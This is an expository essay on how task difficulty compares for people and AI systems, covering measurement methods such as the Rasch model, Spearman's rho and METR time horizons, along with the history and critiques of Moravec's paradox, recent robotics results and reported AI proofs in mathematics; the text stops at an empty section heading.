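# How the difficulty of tasks differs between people and machines

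## What it means to rank tasks by difficulty

To compare difficulty for people and machines, researchers rank the same tasks from easiest to hardest for people and then for a machine, and look at how closely the two rankings agree. Sometimes they disagree badly. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That was enough for a gold medal, and according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the model worked in ordinary language and within the 4.5-hour time limit. Very few people could do the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 elementary questions. In one, the models had to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. Almost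 anyone can see that there are four, but several models from different companies got it wrong.

An *item* is a single question, puzzle, level or position that someone can score as a success or a failure. *Human difficulty* is how hard an item is for a stated group of people. *Machine difficulty* is how hard it is for a stated model, or group of models, under a stated setup. Neither kind of difficulty means much unless the reader knows whose failures or solving times it is based on. A *difficulty ranking* lists items from easiest to hardest for one solver or group.

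### Measuring difficulty for people

The most direct measure of an item's difficulty for people is the share who fail it, and a good estimate requires testing many people. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, an organiser of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people are meant to be able to solve, describes testing it on 400 people. The average person scored 66%, but the pooled answers of five to ten people contained a correct answer to every question, so the claim that people can solve the test is true of small groups but not of a typical individual.

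Smaller samples give a usable average but a poor ranking. ClockBench is a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) made of 180 analogue clock faces. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that its human baseline was five people, who read 89.1% of the clocks correctly. If each person read every clock, they made about 98 errors in total, so all five read at least 82 of the clocks correctly, and those clocks tie for easiest. This is a *ceiling effect*, in which nearly everyone gets nearly everything right and the scores therefore give almost no information about which items are harder.

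The second measure is how long a task takes a human expert. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses it to calculate a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which the model has a given chance of success, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR obtained the human times for its 228 tasks, which were mostly related to software engineering. Engineers made timed attempts at each task, typically about four per task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones, using a geometric mean to limit the effect of one very slow engineer. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid successes, so METR used an expert's figure instead.

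Averaging only the successful attempts can understate how hard a task is. If two engineers finish a task in an hour and two others give up after three, the recorded time is one hour, though the task was harder than that for the group. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with failed attempts counted and found that the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%, because the tasks they had solved now counted as longer. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, so leaving out failures matters much more for measuring how hard a particular task is for people than for estimating the trend.

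How long a task takes and how often people fail at it are also different measures of difficulty. Copying out a long list of telephone numbers takes hours, but hardly anyone fails at it. Most people fail to solve a good riddle, though trying takes only a minute.

The cheapest way to measure a test item's difficulty is to ask experts how hard it looks. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), large testing programmes seldom rely on these ratings because they are subjective and earlier research found that they poorly match the difficulty measured from students' answers. Programmes usually field-test new items instead, by including them unscored in a real exam and seeing who gets them right.

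### Measuring difficulty for machines

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the simplest measure of machine difficulty is the failure rate over repeated runs. Pass@1 is the chance of success on a single run, pass@4 is the chance of at least one success in four runs, and pass^4 is the chance that all four runs succeed. If a model gets an item right on 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, its pass@4 is 99.99% but its pass^4 is about 66%, so how difficult the item appears depends on the measure.

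In Kelly and colleagues' results, the top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1. When the models had to succeed consistently, across repeated runs and across closely related versions of the same question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The benchmark's seed questions were all elementary ones that at least one of five calibration models had failed at least once in four tries, so these scores don't measure performance on elementary questions in general.

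Real runs aren't independent either. Nguyen and Fithian looked at every set of repeated runs by one AI system on one METR task. If the time a task takes humans fully predicted a system's chance of success, and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. For most pairings of system and task, the system either could do the task or couldn't, so running it again added little information.

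The other approach is to count failures across many models, as one would across many people. Nguyen and Fithian used 26 AI systems. Using many models gives a finer ranking than using one, but the group includes both older and newer systems, so a task that only the newest systems solve gets a high difficulty value even if they solve it every time.

A model's score can also depend on its *harness*, the software that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Kelly and colleagues used only single questions with single answers, partly so that scores wouldn't depend on a harness. METR instead gave people and machines the same instructions, the same place to submit a solution and the same scoring program.

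### The Rasch model

Raw failure rates have an obvious weakness. If one group of students sits an easy paper and a stronger group sits a hard one, the two papers may show the same failure rate. *Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of statistical models that deals with this by estimating two things at once from a record of right and wrong answers: an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each item. The simplest member is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

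P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when ability is two units higher, and 12% when ability is two units lower. Because only the gap matters, the zero point is arbitrary, and analysts often set the average difficulty to zero.

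To fit the model, a computer takes a grid of answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item, and searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. The calculation doesn't use the content of the items. An item's difficulty summarizes who got it right or wrong, so it describes the population that took the test.

If a second group is better at every task by the same amount, the model estimates higher abilities for that group and leaves the difficulties unchanged. But it can't correct for a group with different relative strengths. Suppose that in one group 73% of people get a vocabulary item right and 27% get an arithmetic item right, and that in a second group of equal size these percentages are reversed. Fitted separately, the vocabulary item has difficulty −1 in the first group and +1 in the second. Fitted together, both items have difficulty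 0, which is wrong for both groups. Test designers call this *differential item functioning*, and they look for it when they compare groups such as native and non-native speakers. There is no reason to assume that it disappears when one of the groups consists of machines.

Careful studies therefore estimate task difficulty for machines separately. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) applies a version of the Rasch model to a questionnaire with items such as sending files and scanning for malware. It estimates each item's difficulty first from people's answers and then again from answers generated by language models, keeping only the spacing between answer categories from the human fit.

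Nguyen and Fithian fitted an extended Rasch model to METR's tasks, with the 26 AI systems as the test-takers, and plotted each task's difficulty for machines against the time it takes a human. Over the whole range the two rise together, and human time predicts machine difficulty well, but between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve is nearly flat. Tasks that take an engineer 30 minutes were hardly harder for the machines than tasks that take 3 minutes, while tasks that take 5 hours, another tenfold increase, were much harder.

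### Comparing two rankings

Once there are two rankings of the same items, a single number can express how well they agree. The usual one is Spearman's rank correlation, written rho. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and it is around 0 when they are unrelated. Here are five tasks with their places in each ranking, 1 being the easiest:

| Task | Rank for people | Rank for the machine | Difference | Difference squared |
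|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With n items and no ties, rho is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is that sum. For these five items, rho is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6.

With only five items, a rho of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement. Of the 120 possible ways to order five tasks, 21 would score 0.6 or better against the human ranking, so a random order would do so about one time in six. With several hundred items, a rho of 0.6 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Measurement error also tends to pull rho towards zero. Even two random halves of the same group of people won't produce identical rankings, so the fair comparison for a rho between people and a machine is often the rho between two groups of people.

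Rho also does not measure how much harder one task is than another. It would be the same whether task E were slightly harder for people than task D or a thousand times harder.

### Kinds of task, and items within a test

People often confuse two questions about difficulty, but answering one does not answer the other. The first is about whole kinds of task, for example whether chess is harder than walking for people and easier for machines. The second is about the items within a single test, for example whether the exam questions that most students miss are also the ones that a model misses.

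Whether people and machines appear to agree on difficulty can depend on which tasks are compared. Suppose a test has three multiplication problems, with two, four and eight digits, and three pictures of mugs to count, with three, eight and twenty mugs. More digits or more mugs make an item harder for both people and a machine, but people find every picture easier than every multiplication, and the machine finds the opposite. Within each kind of task the two rankings agree perfectly, so rho is 1. Across all six items, each item's two ranks differ by three places, the squared differences sum to 54, and rho is about −0.54. From an accurate reading of their data, someone who tested only arithmetic would conclude that people and machines rank difficulty the same way, while someone who compared arithmetic with vision would conclude that they tend to rank tasks in opposite orders.

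People often sort kinds of task into four cells, which gives a coarser comparison than rho. Most of the examples below come from *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that disputes one popular interpretation of them.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing noughts and crosses; judging how bright a picture is | Playing football; counting the mugs without steam |
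| **Hard for people** | Searching the web; olympiad mathematics | Picking hit songs; predicting share prices |

The post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* calls the top left cell "Boring" and the bottom right one "Impossible". The other two cells, which get most of the attention, hold tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse.

The table depends on where one draws the line between easy and hard. If a task is easy only when at least 90% of answers are correct, reading the clocks in ClockBench is hard for people too, since they fall short by less than a percentage point. Tasks can also change places in the table as models improve, so any entry in the right-hand column needs a date. The best model on ClockBench read 13.3% of the clocks correctly in September 2025. Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives 50.1% for the top model, and Illingworth reported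 66.7% by September 2026.

There are four main views of how the two rankings relate. The roboticist Hans Moravec put forward the oldest in 1988, which is that the rankings are roughly reversed, so machines easily do what people find hard and struggle with what people find easy. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* instead attributes the apparent reversal to the choice of tasks, since researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines ("Boring") or hard for both ("Impossible"). A third view is that people and machines mostly find the same things hard. METR's practice of grading models by how long tasks take people, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) continue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, works only to the extent that this is true. The fourth view is that difficulty always depends on both the task and the solver, so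 no task is hard in itself and there is no single ranking for people and machines to share.

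## The view that easy and hard are reversed for machines

### What Moravec claimed

Moravec set out this view in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers show "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. The paradox compares formal tests and games with seeing and moving. Moravec did not write that every task that is hard for people is easy for machines.

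Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls that by 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level. Someone had to type in the moves, and the best machine roboticists could have built to move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

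Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had noticed the same order of events and thought the difficulty extended beyond perception and movement. His 1982 paper *Why People Think Computers Can't* compares two programs from MIT. James Slagle's, from 1961, used about 100 facts to solve calculus problems well enough to get an A in an MIT exam. Terry Winograd's, from around 1970, needed about 1,000 facts to stack and rearrange children's building blocks. The blocks existed only inside the computer, so the extra knowledge had nothing to do with cameras or motors. The program had to combine facts about shape, colour, space, time and grammar, whereas an expert can often rely on deep but narrow knowledge. Minsky concluded that expert thinking is often simpler than children's play, though he added in a footnote that this is "certainly not always" true.

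Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, blamed the researchers' idea of intelligence. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he wrote that they had equated it with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. They had left out what a four-year-old does without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. Brooks had responded in the 1980s by building robots that sensed and acted without reasoning.

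The most popular version of the idea comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". This is much broader than Moravec's claim, which was about checkers and the eyesight of infants. Taken literally, Pinker's version rules out the "Boring" and "Impossible" tasks described earlier, which are the starting point of Arvind Narayanan's objection to the paradox. Those tasks therefore refute Pinker's version but not Moravec's.

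Moravec later widened his own claim too, estimating in 1991 that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) described these differences as a landscape in which height represents how good people are at a task. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are peaks. He compared advancing computers to a flood that covers the lowest ground first.

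Even in this landscape, the order of difficulty is only partly reversed. Most people find proving theorems harder than adding up figures, and computers were likewise good at arithmetic decades before they were good at proofs. The order differs between people and machines only when the comparison includes perception and movement.

### The argument from evolution

Moravec explained the paradox by the age of the skills. His argument has four steps:

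1. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. Natural selection kept the improvements, so large parts of the human brain do this work very efficiently.
2. People are mostly unaware of that work. They recognise a face without knowing how, and because nearly everyone can do it, it doesn't look like an achievement.
3. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. People do it slowly and with effort, and they take the effort as a sign that the problem itself is hard.
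4. An engineer has to reproduce what the brain does, whether or not it feels like work. The oldest skills should therefore be the hardest to build, while some of the newest may be easy.

*Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986), illustrates the second step. In the late 1960s Minsky and Seymour Papert began building a robot that could play with blocks, and they and their students had to write hundreds of small programs for it. One problem was keeping the robot from taking a block out of the tower it was building and placing it higher up. Few adults would notice this problem. Minsky argued that people are more aware of simple mental processes that work badly than of complex ones that work perfectly, so their offhand judgments about which tasks are simple can't be trusted.

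Old skills such as walking and talking may also feel easy because nobody remembers the years they spent learning them. Stuart Buck suggested this in a comment on a 2024 essay about the paradox by Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Buck's suggestion could explain the feeling without evolution, but it doesn't explain why engineers find these skills so hard to build.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because age alone doesn't make a skill hard to copy. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that the skill must have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Communicating well is little help to an animal whose companions communicate badly, so selection for that skill was weak until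 human culture began to develop rapidly. Even with this condition, the argument assumes that there was a lot to improve. If evolution had found a nearly perfect design for eyesight early on, the next hundred million years would have added very little. Erdil thinks the weak performance of AI on some of these tasks is evidence, though not decisive, that evolution did not find nearly perfect designs that early.

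The size of the genome also limits how much evolution can pass on. Moravec wrote that the brain's sensory and motor areas encode a billion years of experience. But Erdil estimates that the brain's 100 trillion connections hold about 100 terabytes of information, while the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less. Genes can specify the brain's layout, some instincts and a way of learning, but not a finished ability to see, so each child has to learn the rest. If that is right, engineers need a learning method as good as the brain's rather than a billion years of experience, and they might find one quickly or not for a long time.

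### The argument from computing power

Moravec also had an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he held that computers were far too slow to see. He estimated that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories at the time, would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," and compared AI researchers to people trying to design an aeroplane without a strong enough engine.

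By 1998 he had a more careful version, based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The calculation goes like this:

- The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

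From 1960 to 1990, most AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, a thousandth of what was needed to match the retina alone. But Moravec put a person's capacity for general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, so the same computers were over a million times faster than a person at arithmetic. If these figures are right, they are enough to explain the early reversal.

The history of computer vision up to 1998 fitted this well. With 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, and with 100 it could follow a road. Finding objects in a cluttered scene took about an hour at 10 MIPS, and Moravec thought 10,000 MIPS would be enough to do it in real time.

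Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain is much less secure, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec's estimate for the whole brain rose tenfold between 1991 and 1998. He used chess to check it. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the comparison only weakly supports his estimate.

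Others doubted from the start that AI's problem was a lack of speed. *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times more processing power, which was a thousand times what Moravec was asking for.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) before 2030. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion operations per second and puts an H100, a chip widely used for AI, in the same range. An H100 costs far more than the $1,000 Moravec had in mind, but a robotics laboratory can afford one. The chip did not bring robots as skilled as people, so the note's claim that computing power would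 not be enough was correct.

### The weaker modern version

Erdil's essay claims that a task's difficulty for people "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI. That means a correlation around zero or slightly above it, so the essay does not defend a reversal, which would put the correlation near −1. Erdil also rejects the idea that the two are unrelated, arguing that brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways. On this view, there would be a clear correlation if natural selection had not improved some human skills so much more than others.

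According to Erdil, the paradox surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Mathematics looks hard because the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones, while picking up a cup looks easy because almost everyone does it about equally well. But if natural selection has worked on a skill for a very long time, nearly everyone will be good at it, so a small gap between people may be a sign that the skill is highly refined. Erdil predicts that AI will tend to take over first the tasks where, given equal training, the best person is furthest ahead of the median.

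Buck objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players are also far better than everyone else. Another commenter replied that those skills are not old, as walking and running are. An average 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only four and a half times as long as the fastest runners take, but could not beat a top chess player even with four and a half times as much thinking time. The comparison is suggestive, but it sets a ratio of finishing times against the chance of winning a game, which is a different quantity. Without a common unit for the gap between people, anyone using Erdil's rule has some freedom to choose the measure that gives the expected answer.

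Erdil expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science to be among the first tasks that AI takes over, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music and some of the work of senior managers. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later because it demands dexterity. Erdil did not put teachers and pharmacists in this later group, even though they also work in person, because their jobs require little complex perception or movement.

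### How the predictions turned out

Image recognition is the clearest failure of the original view. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won, by a wide margin, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Within a few years the best networks made fewer mistakes on those photographs than a trained person did. According to Erdil, programs also first matched people at marking out the objects in a photograph in the 2010s. Machines became good at recognising objects about a decade before they were any use in research mathematics. Predicting the order from the age of each skill would have given the reverse, because recognising objects is one of the oldest skills there is. Machines still have odd gaps in their vision, as the steaming mugs and the clock faces showed.

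The view has been much more accurate about physical skills, which robots have been slower to gain than Moravec himself expected. In 1991 he forecast that by about 2010 general-purpose robots would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and tune cars, but none could do so by then. He thought that by the 2020s robots might be as smart as monkeys and would rehearse a task in simulation before trying it.

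In a blog post, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores, with five events that each have a bronze, a silver and a gold task. It is a good test of where robots stood at the end of 2025. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for controlling robots, reports how it attempted the events by giving its latest model extra training on each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of data.

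| Event | Hardest task the robot managed | Medal |
|---|---|---|
| Full body | Going through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out | Silver |
| Basic tool use | Using a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Picking up mock dog mess with a bag | Silver |
| Slippery when wet | Washing a greasy pan | Gold |

The robot's body ruled out the other two gold tasks. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules forbid. More importantly, a medal shows only that the robot could do the task at least once. Across the tasks, it completed an average of 72% of the task per attempt and fully succeeded in 52% of attempts, whereas most adults would expect to wash a pan or unlock a door every time.

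The results also suggest that the remaining gap isn't fixed. According to Physical Intelligence, no robot had demonstrated these tasks before. When the company gave the same extra training to a standard model for images and text, with no earlier training on robots, the model never succeeded and got only 9% of the way on average, so a shortage of training data probably explains part of the difficulty. Even experts struggle to predict which tasks will be hard for robots. Holson made using a key the gold task and making a peanut butter sandwich the silver, but the company thinks the sandwich is harder because the robot has to spread the peanut butter with just the right force. These results are a year old, and robots have probably improved since.

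The strongest recent support for the view comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026), though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers.

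The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP and VNP are two classes of algebraic problem, and the theorem implies that the work needed to compute the permanent of a grid of numbers, a quantity calculated from its entries, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

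The best mathematicians in the world had failed to prove any of these, while almost anyone can turn a sock inside out, which makes the contrast a very good example of what Moravec meant. The proofs also fit his 1991 forecast that reasoning programs would be "quite superhuman" within 40 years, and Erdil's forecast that machines would be able to do research mathematics before plumbing.

They fit Moravec's explanation less well. He believed that abstract thought is not very difficult in itself and only seems so because people are bad at it. Some early results supported this. In 1996 a program called EQP took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer to prove the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 60 years. Moravec cited the proof as a sign that the flood had reached the foothills. But the most famous problems took another 30 years. The Navier–Stokes proof alone took the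 equivalent of one agent working for about a century, and Erdil estimated in 2024 that leading AI systems already used more computing power and far more data than a human brain does. Machines did reach research mathematics before housework, but they needed a lot of computation to do it.

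## The view that the reversal comes from the choice of tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks Moravec's paradox rests on hand-picked pairs of tasks, like proving a theorem and turning a sock inside out, that people and machines rank in opposite orders of difficulty. In a January 2026 essay, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the two measures against each other. Researchers who say the paradox holds have instead drawn on the tasks that interest them, which are mostly ones where people and machines differ.

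### Why some tasks get the attention

Narayanan gives a reason why each kind of mismatch gets attention. Football is easy for people and hard for machines, and it makes a good test of progress because people show that it can be done. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for machines, so it makes people more productive and companies spend heavily on it. Tasks that are easy for both get little attention, though programmers solve thousands of them. Tasks that are hard for both, such as deciphering lost scripts, see almost no progress, so there is little to discuss.

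*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), a paper on how researchers compare machine-learning models, supports part of this view. It says that the field has no firm rules about which tasks count, and that researchers tend to choose safe tasks their colleagues already accept. So the tasks in AI papers are not a random sample, though that alone doesn't mean they over-represent tasks whose difficulty differs between people and machines.

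An earlier post on the forum LessWrong attributed the reversal to memory instead. The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People overestimate how often planes crash, for example, because crashes are memorable. The post argued that a computer failing at something a toddler can do is memorable in the same way, while people overlook tasks that are easy for both, such as adding single digits. It concluded that how hard a task is for people has little or no correlation with how hard it is for computers. One of its examples of a task that is hard for both was protein folding, which AI has since become very good at predicting.

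In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, the tasks that people rated hard were more often hard for AI agents too. Of the tasks that people rated hard, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 44.4% of those that people rated easy. A task counted as hard for the agents if five models averaged less than 0.3 out of 1. Someone who looked only at the memorable failures on easy tasks might mistakenly see a reversal.

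Some researchers cite Moravec's paradox even when most of their own data count against it. *CogToM* (2026) tests language models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want or feel. It compares the models' accuracy on each task with how often two human experts agreed on the answers, a rough sign of how easy the task is for people. The two figures were close for most tasks, but on some the experts agreed over 90% of the time while the models scored between 30% and 80%, and on one group of tasks the models scored below 30%. The paper presents this gap as evidence of the paradox.

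### How selection produces a reversal

Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each of the four cells, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated. Researchers then discuss 20 tasks from each cell where people and machines differ, but only 5 from each cell where they match:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
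| **Hard for people** | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

With only two levels of difficulty, the correlation can be calculated from the four counts. It is the product of the two matched cells minus the product of the two mismatched cells, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals. For all 100 tasks this gives (625 − 625)/2,500, or 0. For the 50 that researchers discuss, it gives (25 − 400)/625, or −0.6. The selection has produced a fairly strong reversal from a set of tasks with no correlation. If researchers ignored the matched cells completely, the correlation would be −1.

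This is a case of Berkson's bias. In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out that two unrelated diseases can appear related among hospital patients, because either disease can put someone in hospital. The same problem can arise when researchers filter a set of test tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of dropping every task that either all or none of the other models solve.

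But the calculation doesn't show that the true correlation is 0. Here are three different sets of 100 tasks, with researchers again discussing 20% of the matched tasks and 80% of the mismatched ones:

| Tasks in each matched cell | Tasks in each mismatched cell | True correlation | Correlation among the tasks discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 0.4 | −0.26 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 15 | 35 | −0.4 | −0.81 |

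All three sets look reversed. At these rates of selection, the tasks under discussion would show a positive correlation only if the true correlation were above 0.6. So Narayanan has explained how people could believe in a reversal that doesn't exist, but they would also believe in it if it did exist. Working backwards to the true correlation would require the actual rates of selection, which nobody knows.

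### There is no list of all tasks

Narayanan writes that there are an "endless number" of tasks in each of the matched cells. This strengthens the objection and also makes the true correlation harder to determine. Adding enough trivial and impossible tasks to the example to bring each matched cell to 1,000 raises the correlation to 0.95. But a defender of the paradox could add thousands of long multiplications and thousands of garments to turn inside out, and push it towards −1. No rule determines whether judging the brightness of a picture is one task or a million, so a claim that the correlation across all tasks is positive, negative or zero has no clear meaning until someone specifies the list of tasks.

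Fixed exams avoid part of this problem because examiners choose questions to suit people, and choosing by human difficulty alone can't create a false reversal. If an examiner keeps 20 tasks from each of the two cells that are hard for people and 5 from each of the two that are easy, the correlation in the example stays at 0. In a table like this, such selection can weaken a correlation but can't change its sign. Designers can create a false reversal when they build a test from questions that people find easy and models get wrong, like the question about steaming mugs.

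*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on six kinds of cognitive task made for children. The tasks that were harder for children tended to be harder for the models. Within each task, the correlations between how hard items were for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Six kinds of task are too few to say much about tasks in general, and like most exams, these leave out anything that needs a body. But they show that tasks chosen for people need not produce a reversal, even when they include both vocabulary, which the models were good at, and mentally rotating shapes, which they were very bad at.

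### Evolution and NP-completeness

Narayanan also calls Moravec's evolutionary explanation "highly dubious". The reversal could be real even if that explanation is wrong, but without a good explanation there is less reason to expect the pattern to continue.

Moravec thought that human reasoning depends on much older, mostly unconscious skills. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without these older ones. In late 2026, AI was proving famous theorems while robots were still much clumsier than people, which is evidence against this idea. It doesn't refute the idea, because language models learn from text written by people who had the older skills, and the models may have picked up some of that knowledge second-hand.

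Narayanan's best historical example is computer vision, which was a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox until people stopped mentioning it after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. If people can drop an example once machines master it, the remaining examples will always seem to confirm the paradox. But Narayanan says the breakthrough came late because deep learning, whose main ideas dated from the 1980s, needed graphics chips to work well. That is close to Moravec's other argument, that early computers were too slow for vision.

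The appeal to NP-completeness is weaker. Narayanan lists NP-complete problems among those that are hard for people and will probably always be hard for AI. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. That belief is about how the time needed to solve the worst cases grows as the problems get larger, so it doesn't mean that every case is hard.

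Sudoku is NP-complete when the grid can be any size, yet a laptop can solve an ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle in a fraction of a second. The travelling salesman problem, usually treated as another standard example of this kind of difficulty, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. In 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists, which no person could do by hand. If an item is a single puzzle rather than a family of puzzles, many of these problems belong with the tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, the opposite of where Narayanan puts them.

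### Closed and open-ended reasoning

Narayanan's most important claim about current AI is that it reasons easily only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which even defenders of the paradox list as hard for machines. The essay describes law and scientific research as "still very much unsolved" and suggests that this is because a program can't get instant, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments, as it can on millions of chess games.

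Narayanan's later conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), centers on this distinction and argues that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify. Narayanan also says that AI has more or less caught up with people in how it represents what it perceives, but not in the representations behind creativity and reasoning. This nearly reverses Moravec's order. Narayanan allows for exceptions in narrow areas, such as Paul Erdős's math problems, but says that language models seem nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries.

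AI has since progressed quickly in mathematics. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an August essay, judged AI models to be "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Anthropic had then published only an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, but by November there was a proof. It is now hard to call such results narrow exceptions. But they fit the claim about verification, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, even though finding one is far more open-ended than choosing a chess move.

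Work that can't be checked automatically is a better test of the claim. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge what 41 language models produced on thousands of written tasks from real jobs. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, as Narayanan would expect. But the workers rated 49.8% of the legal responses as good enough to use without edits, and the newest models in the study date from 2025. The figure may overstate the models' ability, since the researchers left out tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to help. By contrast, Epoch AI found in November 2026 that no recent model it tested met its standard for employees on any task from its own work. Tasks seem to get gradually harder for AI as their results get harder to check, with no sharp line between closed and open domains.

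### What defenders of the paradox reply

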